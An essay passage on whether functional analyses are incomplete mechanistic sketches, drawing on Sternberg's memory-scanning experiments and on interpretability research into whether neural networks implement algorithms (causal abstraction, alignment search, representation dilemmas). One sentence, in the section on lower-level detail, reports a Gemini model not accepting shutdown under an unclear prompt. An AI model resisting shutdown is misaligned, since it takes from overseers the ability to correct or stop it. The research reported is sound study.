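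Shapiro's argument is convincing on the question of why the slopes are equal. If neuroscientists discovered which cells compare the digits, we would know more about memory but wouldn't understand the equal slopes any better. Quite different cells would have produced the same slopes if they had also gone through the whole list.

Other questions about the same experiment are harder to answer without structural detail. For example, Sternberg found that each comparison takes 38 milliseconds but didn't explain why. The speed at which nerve cells signal to one another is probably part of the explanation. Sternberg also suggested that people can't check for a match while they are comparing digits. If so, the reason may be that the two processes use the same cells. The same functional analysis can therefore answer one question completely and another only in part.

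### Relevant detail and maximal detail

*Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, which accompany an encyclopedia entry, report that Craver denies believing that adding detail always improves an explanation. Critics often attribute this view to mechanists, and it would make Sternberg's explanation incomplete simply because someone could add to it. Craver says he has long accepted that an ideally complete explanation would often be unwieldy, and that scientists have legitimate practical reasons for leaving things out.

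Allowing an explanation to omit details for practical reasons is a weak concession. A pocket map leaves out small streets to save space, but a larger map that included them would be more complete. Fodor and Cummins make the stronger claim that some facts about the parts don't belong in a psychological explanation at all.

Craver and the philosopher David Kaplan came closer to accepting this in 2020. According to Kohár and Krickel's *Compare and Contrast* (2020), Craver and Kaplan hold that only relevant details improve an explanation, and that which details are relevant depends on what we want to explain. Craver and Kaplan frame what we want to explain as a contrast, asking why one thing is the case and not another. Boone and Piccinini likewise hold that even an ideal mechanistic explanation of a general phenomenon leaves things out.

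In *Abstraction and the organization of mechanisms*, Levy and Bechtel (2013) argue that scientists sometimes explain a system's behaviour by its pattern of connections, without describing its parts in detail. They illustrate this with network motifs, which are small wiring patterns that recur in biological networks. Suppose A switches on B after a delay, and C switches on only when A and B are both active. If A is active only briefly, it will have stopped by the time B starts, and C will stay off. C therefore responds only to lasting signals from A. This is true whether A, B and C are genes, nerve cells or electrical relays, so we don't need to know which they are to understand why brief signals don't switch C on.

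If mechanists accept explanations as abstract as this, they can't call a functional analysis a sketch just because it leaves out structural detail. In *Mechanistic Explanation in Psychology*, Povich defines a sketch as an explanation that lacks relevant details, and an ideal schema as one that leaves out only what is irrelevant to the type of mechanism it describes. By this definition, Sternberg's explanation of the equal slopes is a schema, so mechanists can't call it unfinished. They can still call it mechanistic, because Povich counts any organised collection of entities as a mechanism if their activity together produces the behaviour of the whole, even if the entities don't have neat locations.

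Mechanists can still find fault with particular functional analyses, and they can compare explanations by their power. Povich thinks that, other things being equal, an explanation is more powerful if we can use it to answer more of the relevant questions about what would have happened if things had been different. From Sternberg's account we can work out what would happen if the list were longer or if people stopped at a match, but not what a drug that slowed nerve cells would do. With a good neural account, we might be able to work that out. This is a reason to want the neural account too, but it doesn't show that Sternberg's answer to his own question is incomplete.

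### Which parts, and how far down

To show that a functional analysis leaves out relevant parts, mechanists need a way to tell which parts are relevant. Franklin-Hall argues in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints* that they don't have one. Her example is a nerve cell's ability to release neurotransmitter at one end when neurotransmitter reaches the other. In the textbook explanation, molecules bind to receptors, channels open, and charged particles flow in. The resulting change in voltage spreads along the cell and makes the far end release its own neurotransmitter.

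She then invents a rival explanation that divides the cell into four chunks, each about a quarter of its length. Neurotransmitter changes the state of the first chunk, which changes the state of the second, and so on until the last chunk releases neurotransmitter. This explanation is true, and it describes causal relations between organised parts, but nobody would think it is a good one.

Craver's four tests for a real part, which Weiskopf applied to attention gates, don't rule out a quarter of a neuron. Researchers can detect its properties with several kinds of instrument and intervene on it to change what the cell does. Healthy cells have quarters, and a quarter's ability to pass the signal on is as stable as the whole cell's.

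Craver also proposed that a part belongs to a mechanism if we can change the behaviour of the whole by changing the part, and change the part by changing the behaviour of the whole. Quarter-neurons pass this test. If we damage the second quarter, the cell may no longer release neurotransmitter, and if we stimulate the cell, the state of the second quarter changes. Mechanists could say that the relevant parts are the ones scientists recognise. Franklin-Hall thinks this is like defining a species as whatever taxonomists call a species, which doesn't explain why taxonomists draw the lines where they do.

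She raises a similar problem about how far down an explanation should go. Many mechanists think that we should explain a system by the parts one level below it, so we should explain a heartbeat by the heart's tissues and not by its atoms. They also think that treating the whole heart as a black box explains little. But if describing the heart's parts improves the explanation, it seems that describing the parts of those parts should improve it further, and so on down to physics. Mechanists therefore have to say what we gain by stopping earlier. Kohár and Krickel discuss what they call the "Vertical More Details are Better" objection and believe that mechanists can answer it.

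Franklin-Hall thinks the mechanists' account of explanation is "a story half-told", though she doesn't conclude that it is mistaken. But without the other half, it is hard to tell what would complete a functional analysis. If any true division into parts is enough, we could complete Sternberg's explanation by saying that the front half of the brain does some of the comparing and the back half does the rest. If only the lowest level is enough, neuroscientists' explanations are sketches too, as Weiskopf argued.

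Cummins's standards for functional analysis partly solve the problem. The quarter-neuron explanation does badly by them, because each quarter does much the same thing as the whole cell and the parts are simply arranged in a row. But the standards don't tell us where to stop. An explanation in terms of atoms would do well by them, because atoms are much simpler than neurons and differ from them in kind, and nearly all of the explanation would come from how the atoms are organised. Mechanists therefore have some reason to borrow from functional analysis when they choose parts, but they would need another reason to stop above the level of physics.

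### Contrasts, types and single events

Rumana accepts Shapiro's point about Sternberg and restricts the sketch argument to full explanations of single events. She uses an example from Fred Dretske to show how these differ from contrastive explanations. To explain why Socrates died rather than lived, it is enough to say that his drink contained poison. A full explanation of his death has to include everything that made a difference to it, such as how much he drank and the state of his body.

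Rumana also exempts explanations of types of behaviour. Kim's argument against Fodor counts against this exemption. Kim's example was jade, which can be either of two minerals, jadeite or nephrite. The minerals look and behave alike in some ways, but Kim thought findings about one don't carry over to the other, because they are different kinds of thing. Rumana replies that a generalisation about activities can be reliable even if the objects differ.

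Sternberg's results support her reply. They suggested that some of his participants scanned faster than others, with a standard deviation of about 8 milliseconds per digit. But if people search the whole list, their "yes" and "no" times will rise equally steeply as the list grows, whatever their speed. We can therefore explain the equal slopes without knowing why some participants scanned faster.

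Rumana treats Sternberg's question as a contrastive one about a single participant's response time. The question is more naturally about a type of behaviour, because nobody could tell from one response whether the participant had made three comparisons or six. Sternberg had to average about 95 responses for each point on his first graph. The difference doesn't affect her conclusion, since she exempts both kinds of question.

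However, the exemption for contrastive questions is too broad. "Why does a comparison take 38 milliseconds rather than 10?" is also contrastive, and the answer probably includes facts about nerve cells. Whether we need structural detail depends on which alternatives we are comparing. If the alternatives are different sequences of steps, such as stopping at a match or continuing to the end, a functional analysis may be enough. If the same steps could have led to either alternative, we have to look at what carries out the steps.

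Rumana's restriction also leaves little basis for the sketch argument. She quotes Craver and Kaplan, who write that terms such as "working memory" are "shorthand for a host of features", and that explaining the whole phenomenon would require explaining each of them. By that standard Sternberg's account is incomplete because it covers only a few features of memory, but every neural account of memory is incomplete too. Rumana notes that Craver and Kaplan themselves think the standard is too demanding for scientists with limited resources, and she uses it only to decide whether two explanations are of the same kind. The standard is less useful for showing that functional analyses are incomplete, because published mechanistic explanations don't meet it either.

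### When lower-level detail stops mattering

James Woodward has developed a more precise way to decide which details matter. On his theory of causation, one thing causes another if we could change the second by intervening on the first. Franklin-Hall (2016) objected in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem* that this theory recommends explanations at the wrong level, either too low or so high that they are nearly empty. Woodward (2018) responded in *Explanatory autonomy* to critics of his views on choosing between true causal claims, and introduced the idea of conditional irrelevance.

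A lower-level detail is unconditionally relevant to an outcome if changing the detail could change the outcome. It is conditionally irrelevant, given some higher-level variable, if it makes no further difference once we fix that variable's value. *Autonomy generalised*, which builds on Woodward's idea, describes the higher-level facts as "screening off" the details beneath them. It adds that autonomy can be partial, because some lower-level details may still matter when others don't.

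The three-unit network that outputs the larger of two numbers is a simple example. If the inputs are 7 and 4, unit A computes how much the first exceeds the second, which is 3, and the output unit adds this to the 4 from unit B. The table shows what happens if we change the weights of unit A, the weight from A to the output, or both.

| Change | Amount A adds to the output | Output |
|---|---|---|
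| None | 3 | 7 |
| Double both of A's weights | 6 | 10 |
| Halve the weight from A to the output | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| Make both changes | 3 | 7 |

Either change alone alters the output, so all these weights are unconditionally relevant. But in every row the output is 4 plus the amount that A adds. Once we know this amount, we learn nothing more about the output from the weights that produced it.

Suppose someone asks why the network output 7 rather than 4. We can answer that the first number exceeded the second by 3, and that the network adds any such excess to the second number. If the first number had been 4 or less, the output would have been 4. This answer is a functional analysis that mentions no weights. By Woodward's test, the weights of unit A are irrelevant to this answer because they affect the output only through the excess.

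By Rumana's standard, a full explanation of the same output has to include every weight that made a difference. It also has to include unit C, even though its activation was zero, because if its weight on the second number had been 1 instead of −1, its activation would have been 4 and the output would have been 3. The algorithmic description is then only part of the explanation, as Piccinini and Craver would expect.

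But most of these facts affect the output only through the activations of the three units, which are 3, 4 and 0. If we state the activations and how the output unit combines them, the input weights add nothing to the explanation of why the output was 7, though they help explain the activations. Rumana's argument about single events therefore requires us to count a detail as relevant even if its whole effect passes through something we have already stated. Mechanists can reasonably do so, since the weights are among the causes of the output. Defenders of autonomy can reply that a cause of a cause belongs in the answer to a different question.

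Conditional irrelevance can also rule out too much. Once we know that 7 was the larger number and that the network outputs the larger number, the excess is irrelevant too. If we always preferred the highest-level description that screens off the rest, we would end up with the behavioural description. This is close to Franklin-Hall's worry about empty explanations. To avoid this, we have to say what we want to explain. If we want to know how the network finds the larger number, we can't answer that it outputs the larger number.

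Details that don't matter for some inputs may matter for others. Suppose unit A's activation could never exceed 100. This would make no difference for 7 and 4, but for 250 and 4 the network would output 104 instead of 250. To explain that error, we would have to mention the limit on unit A, which isn't part of the algorithm of adding on the excess. Such a limit is easy to find in a network with only three units, but in a large trained network researchers may not know that one exists until the network makes a mistake.

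Researchers can sometimes answer a contrastive question about a large network without looking for such limits. For example, Google DeepMind's team reworded a prompt to explain why a Gemini model with the same weights accepted shutdown in one case and not in another. But this doesn't explain why the unclear prompt confused this model when it might not have confused a different one. To answer that, researchers would have to find out how the two models differ in their weights or training.

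## When does a network carry out an algorithm?

An algorithm explains what the three-unit network does only if the network follows that algorithm rather than one of the many others that give the same outputs.

Mechanists and defenders of autonomy can agree on that, but they disagree about how the steps of a functional analysis must relate to the system's parts. Piccinini and Craver require specific components, or configurations of components, to carry out the steps, while Weiskopf lets a model's components cut across the system's anatomy. For neural networks, researchers have defined the relation precisely with a condition they call causal abstraction.

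### Making the same change in both places

If a system carries out an algorithm, then changing a value in the algorithm and changing whatever corresponds to it in the system should have matching results. Here are two descriptions of the three-unit network, both of which give the right output for every pair of numbers:

- It adds the excess of the first number over the second to the second number.
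- It checks which number is larger and outputs that one.

Suppose we run the network on 4 and 7. Unit A's activation is 0, but we replace it with 3, its activation for 7 and 4. This is an interchange intervention, and the network now outputs 3 + 7 = 10. If unit A holds the excess, we have changed the excess from 0 to 3, and the first algorithm also outputs 10 after that change. If unit A instead records whether the first number is larger, we have changed "no" to "yes", so the second algorithm outputs the first number, 4. The network outputs 10, so it doesn't carry out the second algorithm, at least not with unit A in that role.

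Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the general condition as an equation. With the translated intervention written as *j*, it is:

τ(Run(*L*ᵢ)) = Run(*H*ⱼ), where *j* = ω(*i*)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *L* | The low-level system, such as a network described by its units and weights |
| *H* | The high-level algorithm |
| *i* | An intervention on the system, such as fixing a unit's activation |
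| *L*ᵢ | The system with that intervention in place |
| Run | Working out the value of every variable, from the inputs onwards |
| τ (tau) | A translation from values in the system to values in the algorithm |
| ω (omega) | A translation from interventions on the system to interventions on the algorithm |
| *H*ⱼ | The algorithm with the translated intervention in place |

On the left, we intervene on the system, run it and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention and run the algorithm. The condition holds if both procedures give the same values for every intervention that ω translates. It covers what the system would do under interventions as well as what it actually does, so it is much stricter than requiring the outputs to match.

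Both *L* and *H* are causal models, which consist of variables and rules for calculating each variable from others. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore think that any precise claim about a brain carrying out an algorithm must start from a mathematical description of the brain. A network's weights already give researchers such a description of the network.

### Two pairs of shapes

Geiger, Harding and Icard's main example is a task that David Premack introduced in 1983. Someone sees two pairs of objects. The objects in each pair are either the same or different, and the person has to say whether this relation is the same in both pairs. The answer is "same" for two squares and two smiling faces, because both pairs match, and also for a square next to a circle and a smile next to a frown, because neither pair matches. If only one pair matches, the answer is "different". Humans and chimpanzees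 can learn the task, but researchers have not found that other primates or pigeons can. Some psychologists thought that it required symbols, and that neural networks could not generalise in the right way.

The obvious algorithm checks whether the members of the first pair are the same, does so for the second pair, and then checks whether the two results agree. Geiger, Harding and Icard set the weights of a small network by hand so that it carries out this algorithm.

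The network has four inputs, two for each pair, and each input is 0 or 1. Two units in the first layer handle each pair. One subtracts the second member from the first, the other subtracts the first from the second, and both replace negative results with zero. The sum of the two units, called *a* for the first pair and *b* for the second, is therefore 0 if the members are the same and 1 if they differ. The four units of the next layer compute *a* − *b*, *b* − *a*, *a* and *b*, again replacing negative results with zero. The output unit gives the first two a weight of 1 and the last two a weight of −0.99, so its output is |*a* − *b*| − 0.99(*a* + *b*), or zero if this is negative. An output of 0 means "same" and anything above 0 means "different".

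| First pair | Second pair | *a* | *b* | Total before the cut-off | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | "Same" |
| Same | Different | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | "Different" |
| Different | Same | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | "Different" |
| Different | Different | 1 | 1 | −1.98 | 0 | "Same" |

The minus sign on the last two weights matters because with a weight of 0.99, two differing pairs would give 1.98, and the answer would be wrong.

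We can now try an interchange intervention with the inputs 1, 0 for both pairs. The members of each pair differ, so the output is 0, which we translate as "same". We then replace the activations of the second pair's two first-layer units, 1 and 0, with those they would have for the pair 1, 1, which are 0 and 0. This changes *b* from 1 to 0 and raises the output to 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, which we translate as "different". For the other route, we translate the intervention as setting the algorithm's check on the second pair to "same". The result of the first check is still "different", so the two results differ and the algorithm's output is also "different".

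The algorithm leaves out much of the network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which develops the mathematics, shows that any alignment of this kind, which assigns separate groups of low-level variables to the high-level ones, combines three operations: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable into one. The same-relation algorithm uses all three. It drops the second layer of units and merges the two first-layer units for a pair into one check. It also counts both 1, 0 and 0, 1 as "different", though the network distinguishes them. This is close to what Fodor and Cummins meant by abstracting from structure, but we can now test whether a particular abstraction is correct.

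The match also has limits, which we can find only by looking at the network. Suppose we set both first-layer units for one pair to 1. The units are equal, which we translate as "same", but they add up to 2. If the other pair is the same, the network's output is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, or "different", while the algorithm's answer is "same". No input can put the two units in this state, because at most one of them can be above zero. Geiger, Harding and Icard avoid the problem by considering only interventions that fit what happens in the network for some input. But the excluded interventions might matter to someone who wants to know what a damaged network would do.

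### Parts that are not units

In the hand-built network, each check corresponds to a particular pair of units. Parts of an algorithm rarely correspond so directly to units in trained networks. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a tiny network to show a less direct correspondence.

The network computes "and" for two inputs, *x* and *y*, each 0 (false) or 1 (true). It has two middle units, whose activations are 0.94*x* − 0.34*y* and 0.34*x* + 0.94*y*. It adds the two activations, subtracts 1.8, and treats a positive result as "true". Only the inputs 1, 1 give a positive result, 0.08, so all its answers are correct. But the first unit doesn't hold the first input. Suppose the inputs are 0, 1, and we replace the first unit's activation with the 0.60 it would have for 1, 1. If the unit held the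 first input, this would change the answer to "true". Instead the total is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, and the answer stays "false".

We can see what went wrong by plotting the two activations as a point on a plane. The network has rotated the inputs by 20 degrees, so each unit holds a mixture of both. If we measure the point along axes tilted by 20 degrees, its coordinates are exactly the first and second inputs. Replacing the first coordinate changes both units slightly, to 0.60 and 1.28. The total becomes 0.08 and the answer correctly becomes "true". The network therefore represents each input separately, but along a direction in the space of activations rather than in a single unit.

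For larger networks, nobody can guess the right rotation, so Geiger and colleagues search for it. Their method, distributed alignment search, keeps the network's weights fixed and trains only the rotation, so that interventions along the rotated axes have the results the algorithm predicts. They measure success by interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of interventions for which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

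They trained a network with three layers of units on the same-relation task, representing each object by an arbitrary string of numbers. It answered correctly even for objects that were not in its training data. In the first layer, a rotation aligned the network with both checks with 100% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing. The best alignment they found by searching through groups of units reached 60%, and the unit-by-unit alignment closest to the rotation reached 73%. Neither is close to a match, though the search covered only groups of neighbouring units and may have missed a better one.

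They could also distinguish the three-check algorithm from one that stores the identity of the first object and makes all its comparisons at the end. The two algorithms predict the same answers, but the second one's best alignment stayed near 50%. They also tried and failed to split the first check into separate records of its two objects. That part of the network's activations stored whether the two objects were the same, but not which objects they were.

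In a second experiment, Geiger and colleagues studied a language model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, as "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies "A man is talking to someone in a car". The model aligned perfectly with an algorithm in which one variable records whether the first sentence's word implies the second's, as "taxi" implies "car". But this time they could split the variable almost perfectly into a record of one word and a record of the other, so the model was storing the two words rather than the relation between them. A perfect alignment can therefore leave open which step of the algorithm the network has reached at that point, which is what a functional analysis is supposed to tell us.

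On the same-relation task, a direction in activation space does well on most of the tests for real parts that Weiskopf borrowed from Craver. Its properties are stable as long as the weights stay fixed, researchers can intervene on it, and it is present whenever the network runs normally. The remaining test, detection by several independent methods, is harder to pass, because Geiger and colleagues found the direction by looking for something that behaves like a step in the algorithm.

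Weiskopf expected that the components of a good functional model might not match any neat structure, and the trained network supports him, since its two checks share the same units. But the result also fits the view of Piccinini and Craver, who always allowed that configurations of components could perform a function. Every unit's contribution to a check is a definite number, so the components of this functional analysis are neither fictions nor placeholders. A mechanist who insisted that each component be a single unit would have to reject a correct account of the network. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) goes further and holds that the fundamental units of computation in networks are "functional, not architectural".

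A rotation is only one way of redescribing a system. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a logic circuit for the same-relation task with two inner variables, one recording whether the first pair is the same and the other holding the final answer. No variable records whether the second pair is the same, but we can work it out by comparing the two variables, since the answer is "same" exactly when the checks agree. If we count this comparison as a variable, the circuit carries out the three-check algorithm. But to set the first check to "different" without disturbing the second, we have to fix the first variable and also replace the rule for the answer, so that it becomes the opposite of the second check. If we allow any redescription, we have to say that this circuit checks both pairs and compares the results, which many people would deny.

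### If anything can implement anything

Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that if carrying out a program only takes some mapping from physical states to the program's states, carrying out a program is trivial. Suppose a rock passes through four physical states, and a program alternates between states P and Q. If P stands for the rock's first or third state and Q for its second or fourth, the rock goes through P, Q, P, Q, as the program does. Searle claimed that, by this standard, the wall behind him was running a word processor.

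If every system carried out every program, saying that a person scans a list in memory item by item would tell us nothing about the person, which would be a serious problem for functional analysis. David Chalmers answered in the 1990s that a mapping between a program and a system must do more than fit what the system actually did. The program's states must have parts, each part must have its own counterpart in the system, and the causal relations among the counterparts must match those in the program. A rock fails this test because nothing about it settles what it would have done if the program had been in a different state. Causal abstraction includes the same requirement, so it might seem to rule out such cases.

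Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that it doesn't. If researchers may use any reversible map between a layer's activations and the algorithm's variables, they can match a network to any algorithm, given five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, as all strings of text or all digital images of a given size can be.
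2. No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations.
3. In every layer, for each possible output, some setting of the activations would lead to it.
4. The network is wide and deep enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit in each layer to spare.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

"Any algorithm" here means any algorithm for the network's task, since the algorithm and the network must give the same outputs. On the same-relation task, a network that meets the assumptions would match both the three-check algorithm and one that compares the objects in a roundabout way.

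The proof builds the map layer by layer. Since no layer loses information, the activations determine the input, and therefore the value of every variable in the algorithm. The map writes these values into chosen coordinates and keeps a record of the earlier ones in the spare room. Swapped values are harder to handle. If both pairs differ and an experimenter changes the coordinate for the second check to "same", the result may be a combination that no ordinary input produces, but the map still has to turn it back into activations. The map's builder can choose any activations from which the later layers give the algorithm's answer, "different". The third assumption ensures that such activations exist, and there are enough for every possible swap because activations are real numbers, which far outnumber the combinations that swaps can produce.

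The network's match with the algorithm therefore comes from the map, which works like a list of right answers. Sutter and colleagues call it a form of extreme overfitting. The theorem shows that such a map exists but not that anyone could find it, so they tested how easily researchers might build one by accident.

They repeated the same-relation experiment with three kinds of map: one that uses the units as they are, a linear one like a rotation, and a flexible non-linear one that is itself a reversible neural network. With linear maps, the checks were easy to locate in the first layer and hard to locate in the third, as Geiger and colleagues had found. With non-linear maps, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer. The most flexible map still gave an accuracy of over 80% on a network with random weights, which had learned nothing.

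They also tested Pythia language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". Their candidate algorithm has a variable for the order in which the names occur, and it outputs the name that the order implies. Of the models they tested, only those with at least 160 million parameters learned the task, but the non-linear maps also aligned the algorithm with the models of 31 and 70 million parameters. They aligned it perfectly with models of every size whose weights were still random. In the 410-million-parameter model, which began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, a non-linear map with eight layers gave nearly perfect accuracy at every stage of training. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only once training was complete.

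In one respect, these experiments raise a bigger problem than the theorem does, because the maps worked even on models that couldn't do the task, which violate the theorem's fifth assumption. But the maps didn't always work. On the same-relation task, even the non-linear map stayed near 50% for the rival algorithm that stores the first object's identity. Sutter and colleagues think their map was too small, since the network's activations do seem to contain that identity.

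This result counts against the view that a match under interventions is enough to show that a system carries out an algorithm, which some functional analysts hold. The random networks are an example of the arbitrary analyses that Piccinini and Craver worried about. But the result also counts against Piccinini and Craver's own position. Every variable in Sutter and colleagues' maps corresponds to a definite configuration of activations, so the random networks have all the parts that Piccinini and Craver require. Mechanists need a way to exclude bad configurations, just as Franklin-Hall argued that they need a way to exclude quarters of a neuron.

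### Thousands of answers for one small network

Forbidding complicated maps does not necessarily avoid the problem. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found that a network can match many algorithms even when each variable must correspond to a group of units. They used networks small enough for a computer to check the possible explanations one by one.

The first example from Méloux and colleagues is a network with two middle layers of three units each. It computes "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One way to build this function from simpler operations is to check that at least one input is true and that not both are. Another is to check whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first. The researchers counted 56 such formulas of limited depth.

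They searched the network in two ways that correspond to common research methods. First, they looked for circuits that still give the right answers when they delete everything else, and found 85. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to assign every unit a logical operation that fit that unit's activations. They found about 536 per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total. Second, they started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of units that matched an algorithm's variables under interchange interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, including at least one for each algorithm.

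As the middle layers grew from two units to five, the typical number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the typical number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Networks that learned several operations at once had fewer explanations, but the number levelled off after four operations. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that did those layers' part of the task.

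Some of this variety may be harmless. A network can contain two circuits that each do the whole job, in which case both descriptions are true. Deleting the rest of the network is also a weak test, because it shows only that a circuit can do the job alone, and the network may not rely on that circuit. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter standards, which would require an explanation to account for the components it leaves out. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss, because they passed an intervention test and include two algorithms with different intermediate steps.

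Mechanists often say that without evidence about components, psychologists can't tell which of several analyses is correct. Méloux and colleagues had complete access to the components and could perform any intervention, and they still couldn't tell. This leaves psychologists no better off, since they have fewer kinds of evidence, but it does undermine the assumption that evidence about components would settle the question. We could accept that several analyses are correct, as Cummins did for grammars. Méloux and colleagues mention a similar view, that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets us predict and control the system.

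### Allowing only simple maps

Researchers who want a stricter notion usually allow only linear maps, such as rotations, because a unit adds up weighted activations and can therefore pick out a value stored along any straight direction in one step. If the value lies along a complicated curve, later layers need more computation to recover it, and it is less plausible that they use it as a single variable.

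Linear maps did better in Sutter and colleagues' experiments, where their accuracy roughly tracked the model's own skill. But they sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, which suggests that part of the skill was in the map. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear account here but admit that they can't formally justify this preference.

Networks do not always store information linearly. According to Geiger, Harding and Icard, researchers have found small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, that store each symbol along a direction set by its identity, at a distance set by its position in the sequence. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no causal variable with a non-linear representation in a large pretrained language model. Some findings are hard to classify, such as the circle in which language models arrange the days of the week. Sutter and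 colleagues count it as evidence against linear storage, while Geiger, Harding and Icard count it as a linear feature with more than one dimension.

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting choice the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables the network uses, but if they allow every map they will find variables everywhere, and they have no principled way to set a limit in between. Sutter and colleagues advise using linear maps when there is reason to think the features being sought are linear, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity.

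Gauderis and colleagues make this trade-off explicit. They propose setting a minimum level of faithfulness and then choosing the explanation with the shortest description. The explanation must also be faithful to each component it describes, not only to the network's outputs. This would rule out a map that contains a long list of answers, because the list would add to its length. The proposal would not always leave a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues found that they couldn't choose among their explanations by simplicity alone, and they ask whether we should dismiss a completely different explanation because it involves one more unit.

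Both restrictions support the mechanists on the question of constraint. Whether a linear map is suitable depends on how later layers use the activations, so judging a functional analysis of a network requires some facts about the network's structure. But neither restriction makes the algorithm an incomplete description of units. Finding the right rotation shows where the algorithm's variables are but doesn't change the algorithm.

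### What a variable represents

Fodor's claim that there is "no computation without representation" suggests a different remedy. On this view, the network carries out the three-check algorithm only if something in it represents that the two faces have the same expression, and a mapping alone can't show that anything does.

Geiger, Harding and Icard list three criteria for a part of a system to represent something in the context of a task. The part must carry information about it, the system must use that information, and the part must be able to misrepresent it. In the hand-built network, the two first-layer units for the second pair of faces meet all three. Their activations show whether the faces match, and the output depends on them. When we patched in "same" for two differing faces, the units misrepresented the pair and the network gave the wrong answer.

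The criterion of error is difficult to apply to trained networks. Suppose a network matches the algorithm on every input except one pair of different objects, for which it enters the state it normally enters for identical objects. We naturally say that it mistook them for identical objects. But by the strict condition, the network doesn't carry out our algorithm. It perfectly carries out another one, which has the same steps plus an exception for that pair, so it makes no mistake at that step. To say that the network made an error, we have to prefer the simpler description even though it fits less well.

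Exact matches between a network and an algorithm are rare outside small examples. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that researchers who study large language models in effect aim for approximate causal abstraction. A functional analysis of such a model is therefore usually an idealisation, and a mechanist who always prefers the more accurate description would have no basis for calling anything the model does a mistake.

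Appealing to representation may not exclude the gerrymandered maps, however. Many philosophers think that an inner state gets its content from its causal role, and we identify that role by finding an algorithm that the system carries out. A map that assigns the network the wrong algorithm will therefore also assign its states the wrong content. A theory of content would help only if it drew on some other source, such as the system's history or purpose. Geiger, Harding and Icard observe that such a theory would have to rest on more than the ability to control a system and predict how it would behave under changes. Even a gerrymandered map fully meets that standard, because it tells us exactly how to control the network.

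### Requiring the algorithm to predict new cases

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem's consequence. On their minimal notion, a network carries out an algorithm if there is any suitable map, but they deny that every true claim of this kind explains much. They think it would be hard to ask for more than a causal match if we wanted to explain only a fixed list of outputs from one network at one time. But we nearly always want to know what a system will do with inputs we haven't tried, or after further training.

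They imagine a child who has learned the same-relation task with shapes and faces, and who can also tell an upward arrow from a downward one. If the child does the task by comparing the objects in each pair and then comparing the results, we should expect the child to succeed with shapes and arrows too, because the steps are the same. If the child fails, we should conclude that what we took for a check on sameness was at best a check on the sameness of faces.

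An algorithm predicts such cases only if the system processes new inputs the same way as old ones. A map that works like a list of answers gives no reason to expect this, because the list has no entry for arrows. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore look for vehicles (physical states that carry information) that are "native to how the system works". They also cite work by Jing Huang and colleagues in which locating an algorithm's variables inside a language model helped predict the model's answers to new questions.

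Sutter and colleagues' own experiments support this standard. Their maps succeeded on new sentences with familiar names, but accuracy collapsed when none of the names in the test sentences had been used to build the map. The maps had captured facts about the familiar names, not a procedure for working out who receives the mango, so a test on fresh examples of the same kind is not enough.

Defenders of autonomy can welcome this standard because it doesn't require neat parts, and because an algorithm that meets it explains new behaviour that a list of weights would leave obscure. Mechanists can reply that the algorithm meets the standard only because of how the network is built. Both are right, but the mechanists' point is about why the explanation works, and Weiskopf never denied that something in the system must make a functional explanation true. He does have to give up the idea that any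 model with well-behaved components will do, since Sutter and colleagues could supply such components for a network that had learned nothing.

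## Can behaviour alone show which algorithm a system uses?

Researchers who can intervene on every unit of a network still have trouble showing which algorithm it carries out. Psychologists have less to work with, mostly evidence about what people do in experiments. Piccinini and Craver conclude that such evidence can't distinguish a theory of how a system works from one that merely predicts its behaviour. David Barrett disagreed in his 2014 paper. He assumed that Piccinini and Craver would accept that behaviour can lend a theory some support, since nearly any correct prediction does, and took them to mean that it never gives us enough reason to accept the theory. Barrett thought it can, and he borrowed his main argument from Cummins.

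### Two ways to multiply

Cummins compares two machines that multiply. One uses partial products, the school method of multiplying by one digit at a time. The other uses successive addition, so to multiply a number by 12, it adds up twelve copies of that number. The machines always give the same answers but take different amounts of time. Suppose successive addition takes one second per copy and partial products takes five seconds per digit of the multiplier.

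| Multiplier | Successive addition (seconds) | Partial products (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 10 |
| 24 | 24 | 10 |
| 99 | 99 | 10 |
| 123 | 123 | 15 |

If we double the multiplier from 12 to 24, the adding machine takes twice as long, but the partial-products machine takes the same time because it slows down only when the multiplier gains a digit.

Cummins calls the adding machine's pattern the "linearity effect". It is a side effect of how the machine multiplies, and nobody would develop a theory of multiplication just to explain it. He thinks psychologists study many such effects because they can use them to decide between theories of the capacities they do care about. In one of his examples, Paul Smolensky and two colleagues showed in 1992 that for any parser (a program that works out the grammar of sentences) written in a certain programming language, someone can build a neural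 network that gives the same parses. We would still expect the program and the network to have very different side effects.

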